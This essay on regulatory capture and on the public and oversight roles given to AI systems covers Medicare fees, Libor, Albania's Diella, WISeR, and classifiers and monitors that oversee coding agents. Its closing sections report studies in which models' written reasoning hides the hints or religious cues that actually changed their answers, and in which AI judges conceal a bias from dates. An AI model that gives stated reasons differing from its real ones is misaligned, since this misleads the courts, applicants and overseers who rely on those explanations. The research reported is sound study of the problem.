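OPC's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026), from the office that drafts federal legislation, already advises that a computer system needs express authority in a statute before it can make an administrative decision under legislation. Departments preparing a bill must therefore consider early how they will use computers in the decisions it creates. That would help with a new scheme, but Robodebt's designers avoided introducing a bill.

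From 10 December 2026, organisations must also explain in their privacy policies how they use personal information in automated decisions that significantly affect people. HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* warns that the duty can apply to ordinary software and to cases where a person makes the final decision. Such a notice might have told Mia that a computer was involved in calculating her debt. She would still have needed a lawyer, or luck at the tribunal, to learn that the calculation did not prove she owed the money.

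## How do outside interests capture a procedure?

Robodebt went wrong inside the government, which wanted the savings. Other procedures go wrong because an outsider who profits from the results finds a way to influence them. The Chicago economist George Stigler gave the best-known account of how this happens, and one of the most pessimistic.

### Stigler's argument

Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually want to be regulated, and that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. Many economists at the time still assumed that governments regulated industries to protect the public, and that a regulator that favoured the industry was failing at its job.

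An industry can ask the state for cash, barriers against new competitors, restrictions on rival products (such as margarine, for butter producers) or fixed prices. Barriers are often worth more than cash, because new firms would enter the industry to share a subsidy. By Stigler's figures, America's oil import quotas cost consumers about $5 billion a year, though $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the industry.

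The quotas cost each of the roughly 200 million Americans at the time some $25 a year, hardly enough to justify studying oil policy. The oil companies had billions at stake and could pay for lobbyists and campaigns. According to ProMarket (2021), Stigler took from the economist Mancur Olson the point that small groups with a lot to gain organise more easily than large groups whose members each lose a little.

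His best evidence concerns the weight limits that American states put on trucks in the early 1930s. Trucks competed with railways mainly over short distances. Limits were stricter where the average rail journey was short, as they would be if railways had influenced them, and looser where farmers owned many trucks. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so could compete with the train. He had less success explaining when states began to license occupations such as barbering and dentistry. Only nine of his 22 estimates were statistically significant.

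Stigler concluded that criticising the federal railway regulator for favouring railways was like criticising a grocery chain for selling groceries. He argued that the regulator would change only if its political support changed.

### A stricter test

Stigler's article never used the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in their chapter on it, but later scholars found capture almost everywhere. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, blame this partly on Stigler's advice to work out a law's purpose from its effects. Almost any regulation makes somebody better off, so anyone who looks for a winner will find one. They ask a person who alleges capture to show three things:

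- what the public interest is in this case, stated clearly enough for others to dispute it;
- that policy moved away from it, towards the interested party;
- that the party meant this to happen, and did enough to explain an appreciable part of the change.

Most allegations of capture don't prove that an outside interest intended to sway the regulator or that it caused the regulator's decisions. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that had created the railway regulator, because such a commission would come to share the railways' view as it aged. His letter, which scholars have quoted ever since as proof of capture, shows only what one lawyer predicted. Stigler's truck data are better evidence, though they don't show what the railways did in most of the states. Carpenter and Moss think the strongest American case is probably the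 Civil Aeronautics Board, which admitted no new major airline between 1938 and the time Stigler wrote. Even in that case, they consider the airlines' role unproven.

They also distinguish weak capture, where the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, from strong capture, where it would be better to scrap the regulation or replace it entirely. An industry can also capture a regulator to loosen the rules, which Stigler largely overlooked. As they admit, the test will miss some real cases because people who bend a rule seldom write down why.

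The drug companies that wanted England's health service to pay more for a year of healthy life openly pressed for a different goal. Influence is harder to see when the interested party supplies the inputs, pays the judge or reports the number that determines its own profits.

### Doctors who value their own work

Medicare sets doctors' fees by assigning each service a number of units, each worth about $33.40 to most doctors in 2026. Some units pay for the doctor's work and the rest for running costs and malpractice insurance. Since 1992 the law has required the units to reflect the resources each service takes, so somebody has to judge how much work a hip replacement takes compared with a diabetes check-up.

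In 1991, the American Medical Association set up a committee to recommend values for physicians' services to Medicare. The society for the relevant specialty surveys its own members about how long a service takes and how hard it is, then proposes a value to the committee. Recommending a value requires a two-thirds majority. Specialty societies hold 22 of the 32 seats permanently, and only one of the four rotating seats is reserved for primary care. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, makes the final decision. Miriam Laugesen and colleagues (2012) found that CMS accepted 87% of the committee's recommendations on physician work between 1994 and 2010.

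The time estimates strongly affect what doctors earn per hour. Suppose a procedure and a long consultation are each worth three work units, or $100.20, because each is estimated to take an hour. If better equipment has cut the procedure to 30 minutes, the doctor who performs it earns $200.40 an hour from work units, while the one who talks to patients still earns $100.20. Medicare must also offset large increases in some values with lower fees elsewhere, so the second doctor helps pay for such increases for the first.

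In 2013 *The Washington Post* reported that the committee's figures allowed 75 minutes of a doctor's time for a basic colonoscopy, which often took about 30. Two years later Congress's auditors found that the typical survey had 52 replies, a response rate of 2.2%. Doctors who reply know that their answers affect their pay.

David Chan and Michael Dickstein (2019) came closest to measuring the bias. They scored how closely the specialties proposing a value resembled those on the committee, and found that a one-standard-deviation increase in this resemblance raised the price by 10%. This is good evidence that the committee's membership affects the fees.

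But Chan and two other colleagues compared the committee's time estimates for common operations with hospital records. The typical estimate was off by about a fifth, but the committee showed no general tendency to overestimate. The errors benefited orthopaedic surgeons and urologists and hurt heart surgeons and neurosurgeons.

The evidence that the Medicare committee is captured meets Carpenter and Moss's test fairly well. The statute supplies a definition of the public interest, some prices depart from it, and affinity with the committee explains part of the departure. Intent is harder to establish, because a surgeon can honestly misjudge how long an operation takes, and some values were right until technology made the work faster. This looks like weak capture mixed with ordinary drift. Medicare would still need a list of relative values if it abolished the current one.

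In its July 2025 proposal for 2026 fees, CMS (2025) criticized the committee's surveys for low response rates and conflicts of interest. It judged the assumed times "very likely overinflated" and proposed cutting the work units of most services by 2.5%, exempting those paid by time, such as office visits. It based the figure on five years of productivity growth and said it might prefer measured times to surveys in future. CMS kept the cut in the final rule and will repeat the adjustment every three years, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Dive Into the 2026 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Final Rule* (2025).

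For the procedure that takes half its assumed time, the cut reduces payment for the doctor's work from $100.20 to about $97.70. Cuts of 2.5% every three years would take roughly 80 years to remove the error. The cut also applies to operations whose assumed times are right or too short. The AMA counted more than 7,000 affected services, 95% of those that doctors provide, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Physicians criticize CMS’ efficiency adjustment*.

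CMS also kept using the committee, and accepted about 90% of its recommendations for 2026. Its proposals for 2027 included some billing codes of its own to replace the AMA's. The Endocrine Society's *CY 2027 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Proposed Rule Summary* described this as a sign that CMS might move away from the committee. The final rule, which CMS announced in November 2026, applies when a patient has an office visit and a minor procedure on the same day. It cuts payment for the cheaper of the two by 20%, because their fees partly pay for the same work.

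### A judge paid by the judged

A credit rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay, with AAA at the top. In the early twentieth century private agencies such as Moody's sold these grades to investors. American bank regulators began to rely on them in the 1930s, and in 1936 barred banks from buying bonds that the rating manuals classed as speculative. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) tied brokers' capital requirements to the ratings of a few agencies it recognised. By the early 2000s mergers had reduced these to three, and newcomers found it hard to get recognition. Stigler would have expected this kind of entry barrier, though there is little evidence that the agencies lobbied for the original rules.

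Meanwhile, starting in about 1970, the agencies switched from charging investors to charging the companies that issued the bonds, partly because photocopiers had made it easy for investors to share a rating manual without paying for it.

These two changes did the most damage in mortgage lending. Under American rules from 2001, a bank that held $100 million of ordinary home loans needed about $4 million of its own capital to cover possible losses. It needed only $1.6 million if it held the same amount in AAA securities made from such loans. Because the bank needed $2.4 million less capital whether or not the AAA rating was accurate, it had less reason to object to a generous rating.

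Banks that sold mortgage securities could choose which agency rated them. Suppose a bank bundles $1 billion of mortgages, and one rating agency would give AAA to $750 million of the resulting securities while another would give it to $800 million. The bank earns more from AAA securities, so it hires the second agency, and the first earns little or nothing unless it relaxes its standards.

In 2006 Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day. It later downgraded 83% of them, according to the official inquiry into the financial crisis. An analyst at its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) wrote to a colleague that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". S&P paid $1.375 billion in 2015 to settle government lawsuits over its ratings, and Moody's paid $864 million in 2017.

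The downgrades alone don't prove that payment by issuers was to blame. The agencies' models also underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide, a mistake many investors made with their own money. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie (2012) found a better test in the 1970s. Moody's started charging bond issuers in 1970 and S&P in 1974. Between those dates, S&P rated the same bonds lower than Moody's did. Once S&P charged issuers too, its ratings rose to match Moody's.

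The 1970s comparison and the internal messages are strong evidence that the private firms judging the safety of assets were captured by their customers, the sellers of those assets. The regulators still wanted banks to hold safe assets, but they had let these firms decide what counted as safe and did little when the firms began working for the sellers.

Congress responded in 2010 by ordering federal agencies to remove credit ratings from their rules. A bank must now satisfy itself that a bond's risk of default is low. The SEC was still deleting references to ratings in 2023. Issuers still pay for most ratings. The Senate had voted for a board that would assign a rating agency to each new security so that issuers couldn't choose their own, but the final law only asked for a study, and the board was never created.

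### A number its reporters profited from

The London interbank offered rate, or Libor, was supposed to show what large banks paid to borrow from one another. Payments on more than $300 trillion of loans and other contracts depended on it. Each morning, every bank on a panel estimated the rate at which it could borrow. The administrators dropped the highest and lowest quarters of the estimates and averaged the rest.

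Dropping the extremes seems to protect the average from a dishonest bank, but it doesn't do so completely. Take a panel of eight:

| | Estimates, in order (%) | Average of the middle four |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 2.00, 2.01, **2.02, 2.03, 2.04, 2.05**, 2.06, 2.07 | 2.035% |
| One bank says 2.10 instead of 2.03 | 2.00, 2.01, **2.02, 2.04, 2.05, 2.06**, 2.07, 2.10 | 2.0425% |

Libor's average excludes the false estimate, but that estimate pushes another high one into the middle group that is averaged, which raises the rate. A trader who receives three months' interest at Libor on $10 billion gains $187,500 from the increase. The bank doesn't have to borrow any money at 2.10%, whereas someone who tries to push up the price in a decision market at least has to put up money.

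By 2005, Barclays' traders were asking the colleagues who submitted the bank's estimates for numbers that would help the traders. A trader outside the bank thanked someone at Barclays for its dollar estimate with "I'm opening a bottle of Bollinger". During the financial crisis, managers also told the submitters to lower the estimates, because every bank's estimate was public and a high one suggested that other banks no longer trusted the bank. Barclays paid about £290 million in June 2012 to settle with British and American authorities, and its chief executive resigned within a week. Other banks' settlements brought the total to several billion pounds.

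Libor meets Carpenter and Moss's test more clearly than the other two cases, because the traders described in writing what they wanted and why. The criminal courts still had difficulty, because banks submitted estimates of what they *could* pay to borrow, and a range of estimates might be defensible. In 2022 an American appeals court threw out the convictions of two former Deutsche Bank traders because prosecutors hadn't shown that the bank could not have borrowed at the rates it submitted. In 2025 Britain's Supreme Court quashed the conviction of Tom Hayes, the best-known Libor trader, because the trial judge had treated it as a matter of law that an estimate influenced by trading positions couldn't be genuine. The jury should have decided whether Hayes's estimates were honest.

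Regulators first tried to make the banks base their estimates on real loans, but there were too few. For one combination of currency and loan length, the panel banks made only 15 suitable transactions in 2016. In 2018 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York began publishing a replacement for the dollar rate, the Secured Overnight Financing Rate (SOFR). It is calculated from real overnight loans backed by US government bonds, worth around $1 trillion a day or more, so moving it would take a very large volume of real trades. The last dollar Libor panel stopped in June 2023.

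### Expertise or capture?

An agency that accepts 87% of a committee's advice may be captured, or the committee may usually be right. Carpenter showed in an earlier mathematical model that a regulator can favour big companies without any lobbying. If it knows less about newcomers, it will take longer to approve their products. Established firms will benefit from this caution, so an outsider who looked only at who gained would wrongly conclude that the regulator had been captured.

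Interested parties also have relevant expertise. Chan and Dickstein found that proposals from specialties close to the Medicare committee contained less hard data. But private insurers, who are free to set their own prices, followed Medicare's prices more closely when the specialty and the committee had more in common. This suggests that members who understand a service bring useful knowledge as well as bias, and that replacing them with people unfamiliar with the service could make some prices worse.

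In 2025, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services rejected the American Medical Association's new survey of what it costs doctors to run a practice, because the samples were small and the response rates low. The agency therefore kept using the association's 2008 survey.

SOFR is much harder to rig than Libor, but it doesn't reflect the risk of lending to banks, which lenders want to know. When markets panicked in March 2020, three-month dollar Libor rose because banks had become riskier borrowers, while SOFR fell almost to zero. A bank whose loans follow SOFR can therefore find its own borrowing costs rising in a crisis while its customers pay less. Bloomberg offered a rate that tracked banks' borrowing costs, but American and international regulators worried that, like Libor, it was based on markets with little trading. Bloomberg ended it in 2024.

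Taking ratings out of the rules created an opening for a different interest, the insurers. American state insurance regulators replaced ratings of mortgage securities with loss estimates from two investment firms, PIMCO and BlackRock. Bo Becker and Marcus Opp (2013) found that insurers then needed far less capital than the ratings would have required. The AAA ratings had also been less disastrous than the downgrades suggest. Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig (2018) calculated that AAA mortgage securities had lost 2.3% on average by 2013. That is a large loss for an investment sold as nearly riskless, and government rescues may have kept it from being larger.

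### How long it took to notice

| Procedure | Problem began | What exposed it | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare's values | 1992, with the fee schedule | Operating-room logs, 2006 | 2.5% cut, 2026 |
| Credit ratings | Early 1970s, when issuers began to pay | Mass downgrades from 2007 | Law of 2010 |
| Libor | 2005 at the latest | Comparison with other market prices, 2008 | Fines from 2012; dollar panel closed in 2023 |

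In each case somebody had to find a figure that the interested party didn't control. Nancy McCall and colleagues compared surgeons' estimates with operating-room logs in 2006, 14 years after the fee schedule began. CMS took another 20 years to cut the work values across the board. In a statement quoted in Open Minds' *Final Medicare Physician Fee Schedule For 2026 Includes Policies To Address Undervaluation*, CMS said that Congress's Medicare commission, its auditors and researchers "across the political spectrum" had already criticised the distorted values.

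The independent figure for checking mortgage ratings was the number of families who stopped paying, and it came too late to prevent the losses. Ordinary company bonds had given little warning because highly rated bonds rarely default, even when their ratings are slightly too high.

*The Wall Street Journal* questioned Libor in the spring of 2008, because banks were reporting low borrowing costs while the price of insurance against their default soared. That April, a Barclays employee told the New York Fed that the bank wasn't posting an honest rate. The Fed sent the Bank of England suggestions for reform within weeks, but the first fine came four years later. Comparing reported borrowing costs with insurance prices could expose banks that all reported too little in a crisis, but the traders had moved the rate by less than a hundredth of a percentage point at a time, too little to distinguish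 from noise. Investigators discovered the traders' manipulation by reading their messages, some of which had been in the banks' own records since 2005.

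## Which public roles have AI systems been given so far?

Governments have used software to find debts and score defendants for years. Since 2025 some have also announced roles for AI systems that can read documents and write text, but the announcements don't reliably show how much authority the systems have. For example, Albania calls a chatbot a minister, while an American system with no title helps decide whether an elderly patient gets a spinal injection. It is more useful to ask what each system does, who signs the decision, who can appeal and who supplies the software.

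### Albania's AI minister

On 11 September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system, Diella, as minister for public procurement. It was supposed to independently assess every bid for a government contract, according to Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025). Diella was already a chatbot on the government's online portal. The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) had built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, as Pérez (2026) reports in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*.

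Diella isn't legally a minister. The cabinet that the president approved four days later didn't include it. His decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister", and the constitution requires every cabinet member to be a natural person, according to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025). The actor Anila Bisha, whose face and voice the avatar uses, has sued the cabinet, AKSHI, a private company and Rama for €1 million because she had agreed only to the chatbot. The government rejects her claim.

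There is no public evidence that Diella had decided any tenders by late 2026. It was still a chatbot in February, as Shehu (2026) found in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*. It helps people apply for documents online, which gives officials fewer chances to ask for bribes, according to Jakes in *Diella's creators accused of corruption, Rama refuses to talk about Balluku's arrest*. The procurement system may not be Diella, because Brojka (2026) understood that AKSHI would buy a different AI system for that work. Brojka's paper for the think tank European Movement Albania, *AI in Public Procurement in Albania*, also described the prime minister's announcement as bordering on public relations.

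Firms that bid for Albanian public contracts currently have to collect certificates from various offices and submit them. Under the government's planned system, software would gather the information from more than 40 public registries, and a firm could release it with one click. Rama argued that officials would then be unable to tamper with a bidder's papers, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Albania records positive progress in Public Procurement*. The system would also help write technical specifications, set the maximum price and evaluate bids. Anyone who objected could have the whole process reviewed by hand.

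Experts had written 450 pages of specifications for the system, and the World Bank had raised no objection. But the agency later described much less than Rama had promised in 2025. Its *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar* quoted him as ready to *start* building the system, and added that people would still make the decisions.

Taking documents from registries would remove one opportunity for fraud, but it would give more power to whoever maintains the registries and the software. Judging by Rama's own figures, Albania had already made progress without AI. Contracts awarded without competition fell from 31% of procedures in 2012 to 2.4% last year.

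### The case against the agency's leaders

In December 2025 Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors moved against eight people in an investigation of the agency AKSHI. Its director and her deputy were put under house arrest, according to Tirana Times (2025). Prosecutors accuse senior officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks, some of them in cash hidden in wine boxes. They also suspect that somebody kidnapped a technology entrepreneur to make him drop his appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. Courts have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets.

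These details come from an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, summarised in IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). Nobody had been indicted by August 2026, and the contract to develop Diella was not among the suspect tenders. In November the former director was still under investigation, but the High Court had replaced her house arrest with a duty to report to the police twice a month, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK*.

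The allegations make AKSHI a questionable choice to build or buy the software that evaluates bids, though they are unproven and don't show that anyone tampered with Diella. Rama has since announced a separate state-owned technology company to work alongside AKSHI.

### Medicare's AI reviewers

Traditional Medicare seldom requires doctors to get approval before treating a patient. That changed on 1 January 2026 for more than a dozen procedures in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The pilot, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, is due to run until the end of 2031. It covers treatments that Medicare's managers suspect are often useless, such as steroid injections for back pain and some electrical nerve stimulators.

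A doctor sends a request, and one of six technology companies uses AI to check it against Medicare's coverage rules. A human clinician must review every refusal, but approvals don't require human review. The doctor can resubmit a refused request with more evidence. A formal appeal is generally possible only after the doctor has treated the patient and Medicare has refused to pay, so someone has to risk bearing the cost of treatment before an appeal can begin.

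The companies earn a share of what Medicare saves when a request doesn't lead to a paid claim. That share can be as much as 20%, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that sued the government for records of the pilot. If Medicare would pay $5,000 for a procedure, a company on the top rate earns nothing for approving the request and $1,000 for refusing it, but loses the $1,000 if the patient wins an appeal. The EFF found in the programme's reporting guide that low quality scores reduce payments by only 5 to 10%, so a company with bad scores would still get at least $900. Medicare's ordinary claims contractors have no such stake in refusals, because Medicare just reimburses their reviewing costs.

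In the first three months, two companies refused more than 20,000 requests, and one of them, Virtix Health, refused more than it approved. In Texas, about 62% of requests were approved on first submission and 84% after further review, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*. More than half of the requests not approved at first were approved later. Missing paperwork may explain many of these cases, but the patients still had to wait.

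Medicare's managers soon complained too. On 6 February they told the New Jersey contractor, Genzeon, that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days, although the company was supposed to decide within three. The Arizona contractor, Zyter, had sent no decision letters by late February, and the Ohio contractor missed two deadlines for opening its website. Lars Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes Medicare's letters to the contractors, which the government released because of the lawsuit. Genzeon accepted responsibility, and Zyter blamed technical problems during a rushed start. In an April survey, 16 hospitals in Washington said that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two.

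### Did WISeR cut wasteful care?

Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett published the best evidence so far in the medical journal *JAMA* in October 2026. They compared health records from the six states with records from other states. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, gives their figures for the first six months:

| Service | Change in WISeR states | Change elsewhere |
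|---|---|---|
| Steroid injections in the spine | −7% | +14% |
| Other services under WISeR | −22% | −4% |
| Services planned for WISeR but never added | −2% | +5% |

WISeR probably reduced the treatments it targeted. If something else had reduced treatment in the six states, the services in the last row should also have fallen sharply, but the difference there was not statistically significant.

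It is less clear that this was an improvement, because Neprash and Barnett couldn't tell whether the patients who went without treatment would have benefited from it. The effect also shrank between the first quarter and the second. One possible reason is that the early backlogs delayed treatment without preventing it, in which case some of the savings will disappear. Doctors may also have learned to write requests that get approved.

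Congress hasn't settled whether the pilot should continue. In May the Government Accountability Office (GAO 2026), which audits the government for Congress, decided that the notice launching WISeR was a rule that officials should have submitted to Congress before it took effect. In a passage Lars Hanson quotes, it found that the notice "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over some claims to the companies. In July the Senate voted 50–46 against taking up a repeal. A House committee had approved a ban on funding the pilot, but the bill containing it stalled. The temporary spending law that keeps WISeR going expires on 11 December.

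### Drafting rules and laws

In January 2026 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to use Google's Gemini model to draft regulations. The department's rules cover aircraft, pipelines and trains that carry dangerous chemicals. Its leaders wanted a draft ready for White House review within 30 days, and a presenter told staff that Gemini could do 80 to 90% of the writing. The department's top lawyer said the rules only needed to be "good enough", not perfect.

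An official must still sign each regulation. The department normally has to publish a proposal and consider public comments first, and people affected by the final rule can challenge it in court. Gemini's formal role is only to draft, but a draft settles many details that a busy official may never reconsider. The time saved also comes partly from skipping work in which staff would have noticed problems. Public comments could catch some mistakes, though mostly those that matter to organisations with lawyers.

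In April 2025 the cabinet of the United Arab Emirates approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office, which would use AI to link the country's laws to court rulings and public services, track the laws' effects and suggest amendments. The country's rulers still decide what becomes law. The government expected the plan to speed up lawmaking by as much as 70%, but the forecast did not cover the quality of the laws.

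The Emirates also announced that a "National AI System" would join the cabinet as an advisory member from January 2026. The title resembles Diella's, but the word "advisory" makes its authority clearer. The system could still be influential, especially because the country has no elected parliament with the power to block draft laws, and its Federal National Council is mainly consultative.

### Helping inspectors choose

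Regulators and auditors more often use AI to choose what to examine. The US Food and Drug Administration introduced an AI assistant called Elsa in June 2025 and said it was already using the assistant to identify high-priority inspection targets. In Brazil, federal auditors search tenders for signs of fraud with a system called Alice, which Brojka lists among several such tools. Portugal's Court of Auditors also uses AI because checking contracts takes many staff.

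A person still inspects the factory or examines the contract, and the firm can answer the findings. But if the software gives a dangerous factory a low priority and no inspection happens, there is nothing to appeal against, and the people who might be harmed won't know about it. The Dutch childcare model had the opposite problem. It led investigators to families who had done nothing wrong, though those families could at least see that they were under investigation.

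### AI systems that oversee other AI systems

AI developers have given their models more direct authority, but over software and its users rather than public benefits. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added classifiers, which are separate AI models that check requests and answers and block any likely to help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. They work in real time, so no employee approves each block.

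Other monitors supervise agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer. Anthropic's coding agent originally asked users for permission before running many commands. Users approved 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic, and many users had probably stopped reading them. In March 2026 the company introduced an "auto mode" in which a classifier decides whether a command may run. If the classifier blocks too many commands, the agent stops and asks the user. The same month, OpenAI described a weaker arrangement for the coding agents its own staff use. A model reviews what an agent has done and alerts people to suspicious behaviour, and they decide how to respond.

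These arrangements matter to the public because developers cite this monitoring when they argue that their models are safe enough to release. The same company often trains the model, writes the rules it must follow and supplies the monitor that enforces them. This creates a conflict of interest similar to that of a bank rating its own bonds, although the developer also has a reason to monitor well, because it loses customers if its agent deletes their files.

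### How much authority do these systems have?

| Authority | System | Who makes the final decision | How someone can object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Gemini at the US Department of Transportation | Official who signs the rule | Public comments, then the courts |
| Recommending | AI for lawmaking in the Emirates | The country's rulers | No separate route announced |
| Recommending | Elsa and Alice | Inspectors and auditors | Answer the inspector's findings |
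| Recommending | OpenAI's monitor of internal agents | Employees | Raise it inside the company |
| Deciding subject to appeal | WISeR | Company's clinician for refusals; no clinician required for approvals | Resubmit, or appeal after Medicare refuses the claim |
| Deciding, often finally | Anthropic's classifiers | Nobody reviews each block in advance | Rephrase the request or complain to the company |

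Diella isn't in the table because it answers questions on a website and has no authority over tenders. If Albania builds the system Rama describes and keeps people in charge of decisions, Diella will belong with the recommending systems.

WISeR is the hardest to classify. A clinician has to agree to any refusal, so the AI arguably only makes recommendations. But the clinician works for a company that earns more from refusals, and if the review is quick, the AI's recommendation will usually stand. The records released so far don't show how long clinicians spend on each case or how often they disagree with the software.

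The classifiers have the most independent authority, but a single mistake usually does little more than block a user's answer or command. No system in the table makes the final decision on anyone's benefits or liberty. Albania's procurement law could give AI a more consequential role. Amendments passed in 2024 let AI help freeze a tender automatically after a complaint and unfreeze it once there is a response. Wrongly freezing a tender could delay a hospital, and unfreezing one too early could let the government sign a contract before anyone has properly examined the complaint.

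## Can an AI overseer be held to account?

Unlike a funding formula, a language model can answer questions about its own decisions. If it advises against a spinal injection or freezes a tender, somebody can ask it why and get a fluent reply. Accountability in Bovens's sense requires information, justification and the possibility of consequences. Software is easier to examine than an official, but the reasons it gives are often wrong or incomplete, and nobody can punish it.

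### Running the same file twice

Suppose a ministry uses an AI system to audit the pupil counts that schools report, and the system freezes payments to a religious school. The head teacher suspects that religion was a factor. If an official had made the decision, an investigator could ask the official why, but the official might lie or not know, and couldn't forget the file and judge it afresh. With the AI system, a technician can remove the school's religion from the file, resubmit it with everything else unchanged to see whether the decision changes, and repeat the test on a thousand other schools.

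One changed answer proves little, because AI systems also change their answers for trivial reasons. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Names Change Verdicts*, gave 11 models short descriptions of cases such as loan applications and sentencing decisions. Altering only the punctuation or one synonym changed about 5% of decisions. Altering a detail that should be irrelevant, such as a person's name or the prestige of a source, changed between 1.1% and 7.7%, depending on the model, so most models were close to that 5% or below it. The rate was much higher for investment advice, where 22.6% of decisions changed with the credentials of whoever had supplied the analysis, though that figure rests on only about 110 trials.

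The direction of the changes helps to separate bias from noise. Suppose the audit system freezes payments to 60 schools only when their files mention religion, and to 20 only when they don't. Random changes would go both ways about equally, so the surplus of 40 suggests bias. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) applied this kind of test to seven models. Across 2,500 loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence identified them as members of a minority religion. The study also used another AI to suggest which facts to vary, which revealed effects that earlier studies had missed, such as a preference for job applicants who spoke better Spanish.

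These tests can't show that a decision is right. Robodebt's income averaging would have passed all of them because it ignored names and religion, even though it miscalculated people's debts. To catch that kind of error, an examiner needs some correct answers to compare the decisions with, such as incomes taken from payslips.

Software is also easier to correct. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, points out that overturning one biased official's decision does little for the people who come before her next, whereas a court that orders a repair to an algorithm improves every later case. (Of course, a bad update spreads just as fast.)

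All this depends on what the agency has kept. If the supplier replaces the model in April, an examiner who replays a March decision in May is testing the wrong model. The agency has to store the March version, along with its instructions and any documents it looked up. Caputo would require a "Model and System Dossier" for each important system, covering its data, test results and changes, and whether human reviewers ever disagree with it. If an update substantially altered who got refused, or why, the agency would have to announce and explain the update, because it would in effect have changed the rule.

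Outsiders need access too, but suppliers often claim their models are trade secrets. Caputo suggests that courts let a challenger's experts examine the system under a confidentiality order. He thinks a system too secret for anyone to evaluate shouldn't decide people's rights.

### What the law asks of an expert agency

American courts and legislators already oversee agencies that know more than they do. In his 2025 paper, Caputo argues that the law they use for this, administrative law, offers a model for delegating to AI. He takes several requirements from it:

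- **Limited delegation.** Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and must be explicit before the agency settles a question of major importance. An AI system would likewise get a specific task and a stated goal.
- **Real reasons.** An agency must give its true reasons for a decision, and plausible ones that it invents afterwards don't count.
- **Public comment.** People affected by a proposed rule can object, and the agency has to take their objections into account.
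- **Reserved questions.** People would set the most serious rules themselves, or closely instruct the AI that drafted them. Caputo's examples are critical risk thresholds and the military use of autonomous AI.

For example, an AI developer has a limited number of specialists who attack its models to find weaknesses. Caputo would consider letting an AI assign these specialists to different risks, as long as it explained the allocation and a person approved any very large shift.

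Public comment could help with the school audits. Head teachers might warn the ministry that pupils who move house mid-year will look like invented pupils. But while comment works for general rules, it can't take place before each of thousands of quick decisions. Caputo reports in his later article that AI-written comments already flood American rulemaking, which makes it harder to find out what the public thinks.

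The requirement to give real reasons is the hardest for AI to meet. Courts can't observe what an official was thinking, so they have to rely on what the agency writes down. In 2025 Caputo hoped that monitoring a model's written reasoning, or studying its internal computations, might give courts a better guarantee that the stated reasons are the real ones than they get from human agencies. The evidence on written reasoning is discouraging so far.

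### Do the stated reasons match the real ones?

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. To test whether this reasoning discloses what influenced the answer, researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions it. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. In *Lie to Me* (2026), Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%.

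Applicants usually see only the final answer, which tends to reveal less than the model's working. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a keyword search in which the models' working mentioned the hint in 87.5% of cases, but their final answers did so in only 28.6%. The higher figure probably overstates how often the working disclosed the hint's influence, since a mention isn't necessarily an admission that the hint mattered. Still, an agency that keeps only the letter it sends out will lose much of the evidence.

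Exam questions with planted hints are artificial. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that written reasoning alone isn't an adequate explanation, but they also cite a warning that hint tests can overstate the problem. The loan experiment is closer to a public decision. When the sentence about religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's verdict, the model's reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it treated the applicant's debts as insurmountable in one and as outweighed by good credit in the other. A court that saw only one of these explanations would have no reason to doubt it.

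AI systems that grade work have the same problem. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) asked six older models to pick the better of two texts that carried false labels. On factual questions, GPT-4o picked a given answer 30 percentage points more often when it was labelled "2025" and the other "1950" than when the labels were swapped. GPT-4o never mentioned the dates in its reasons.

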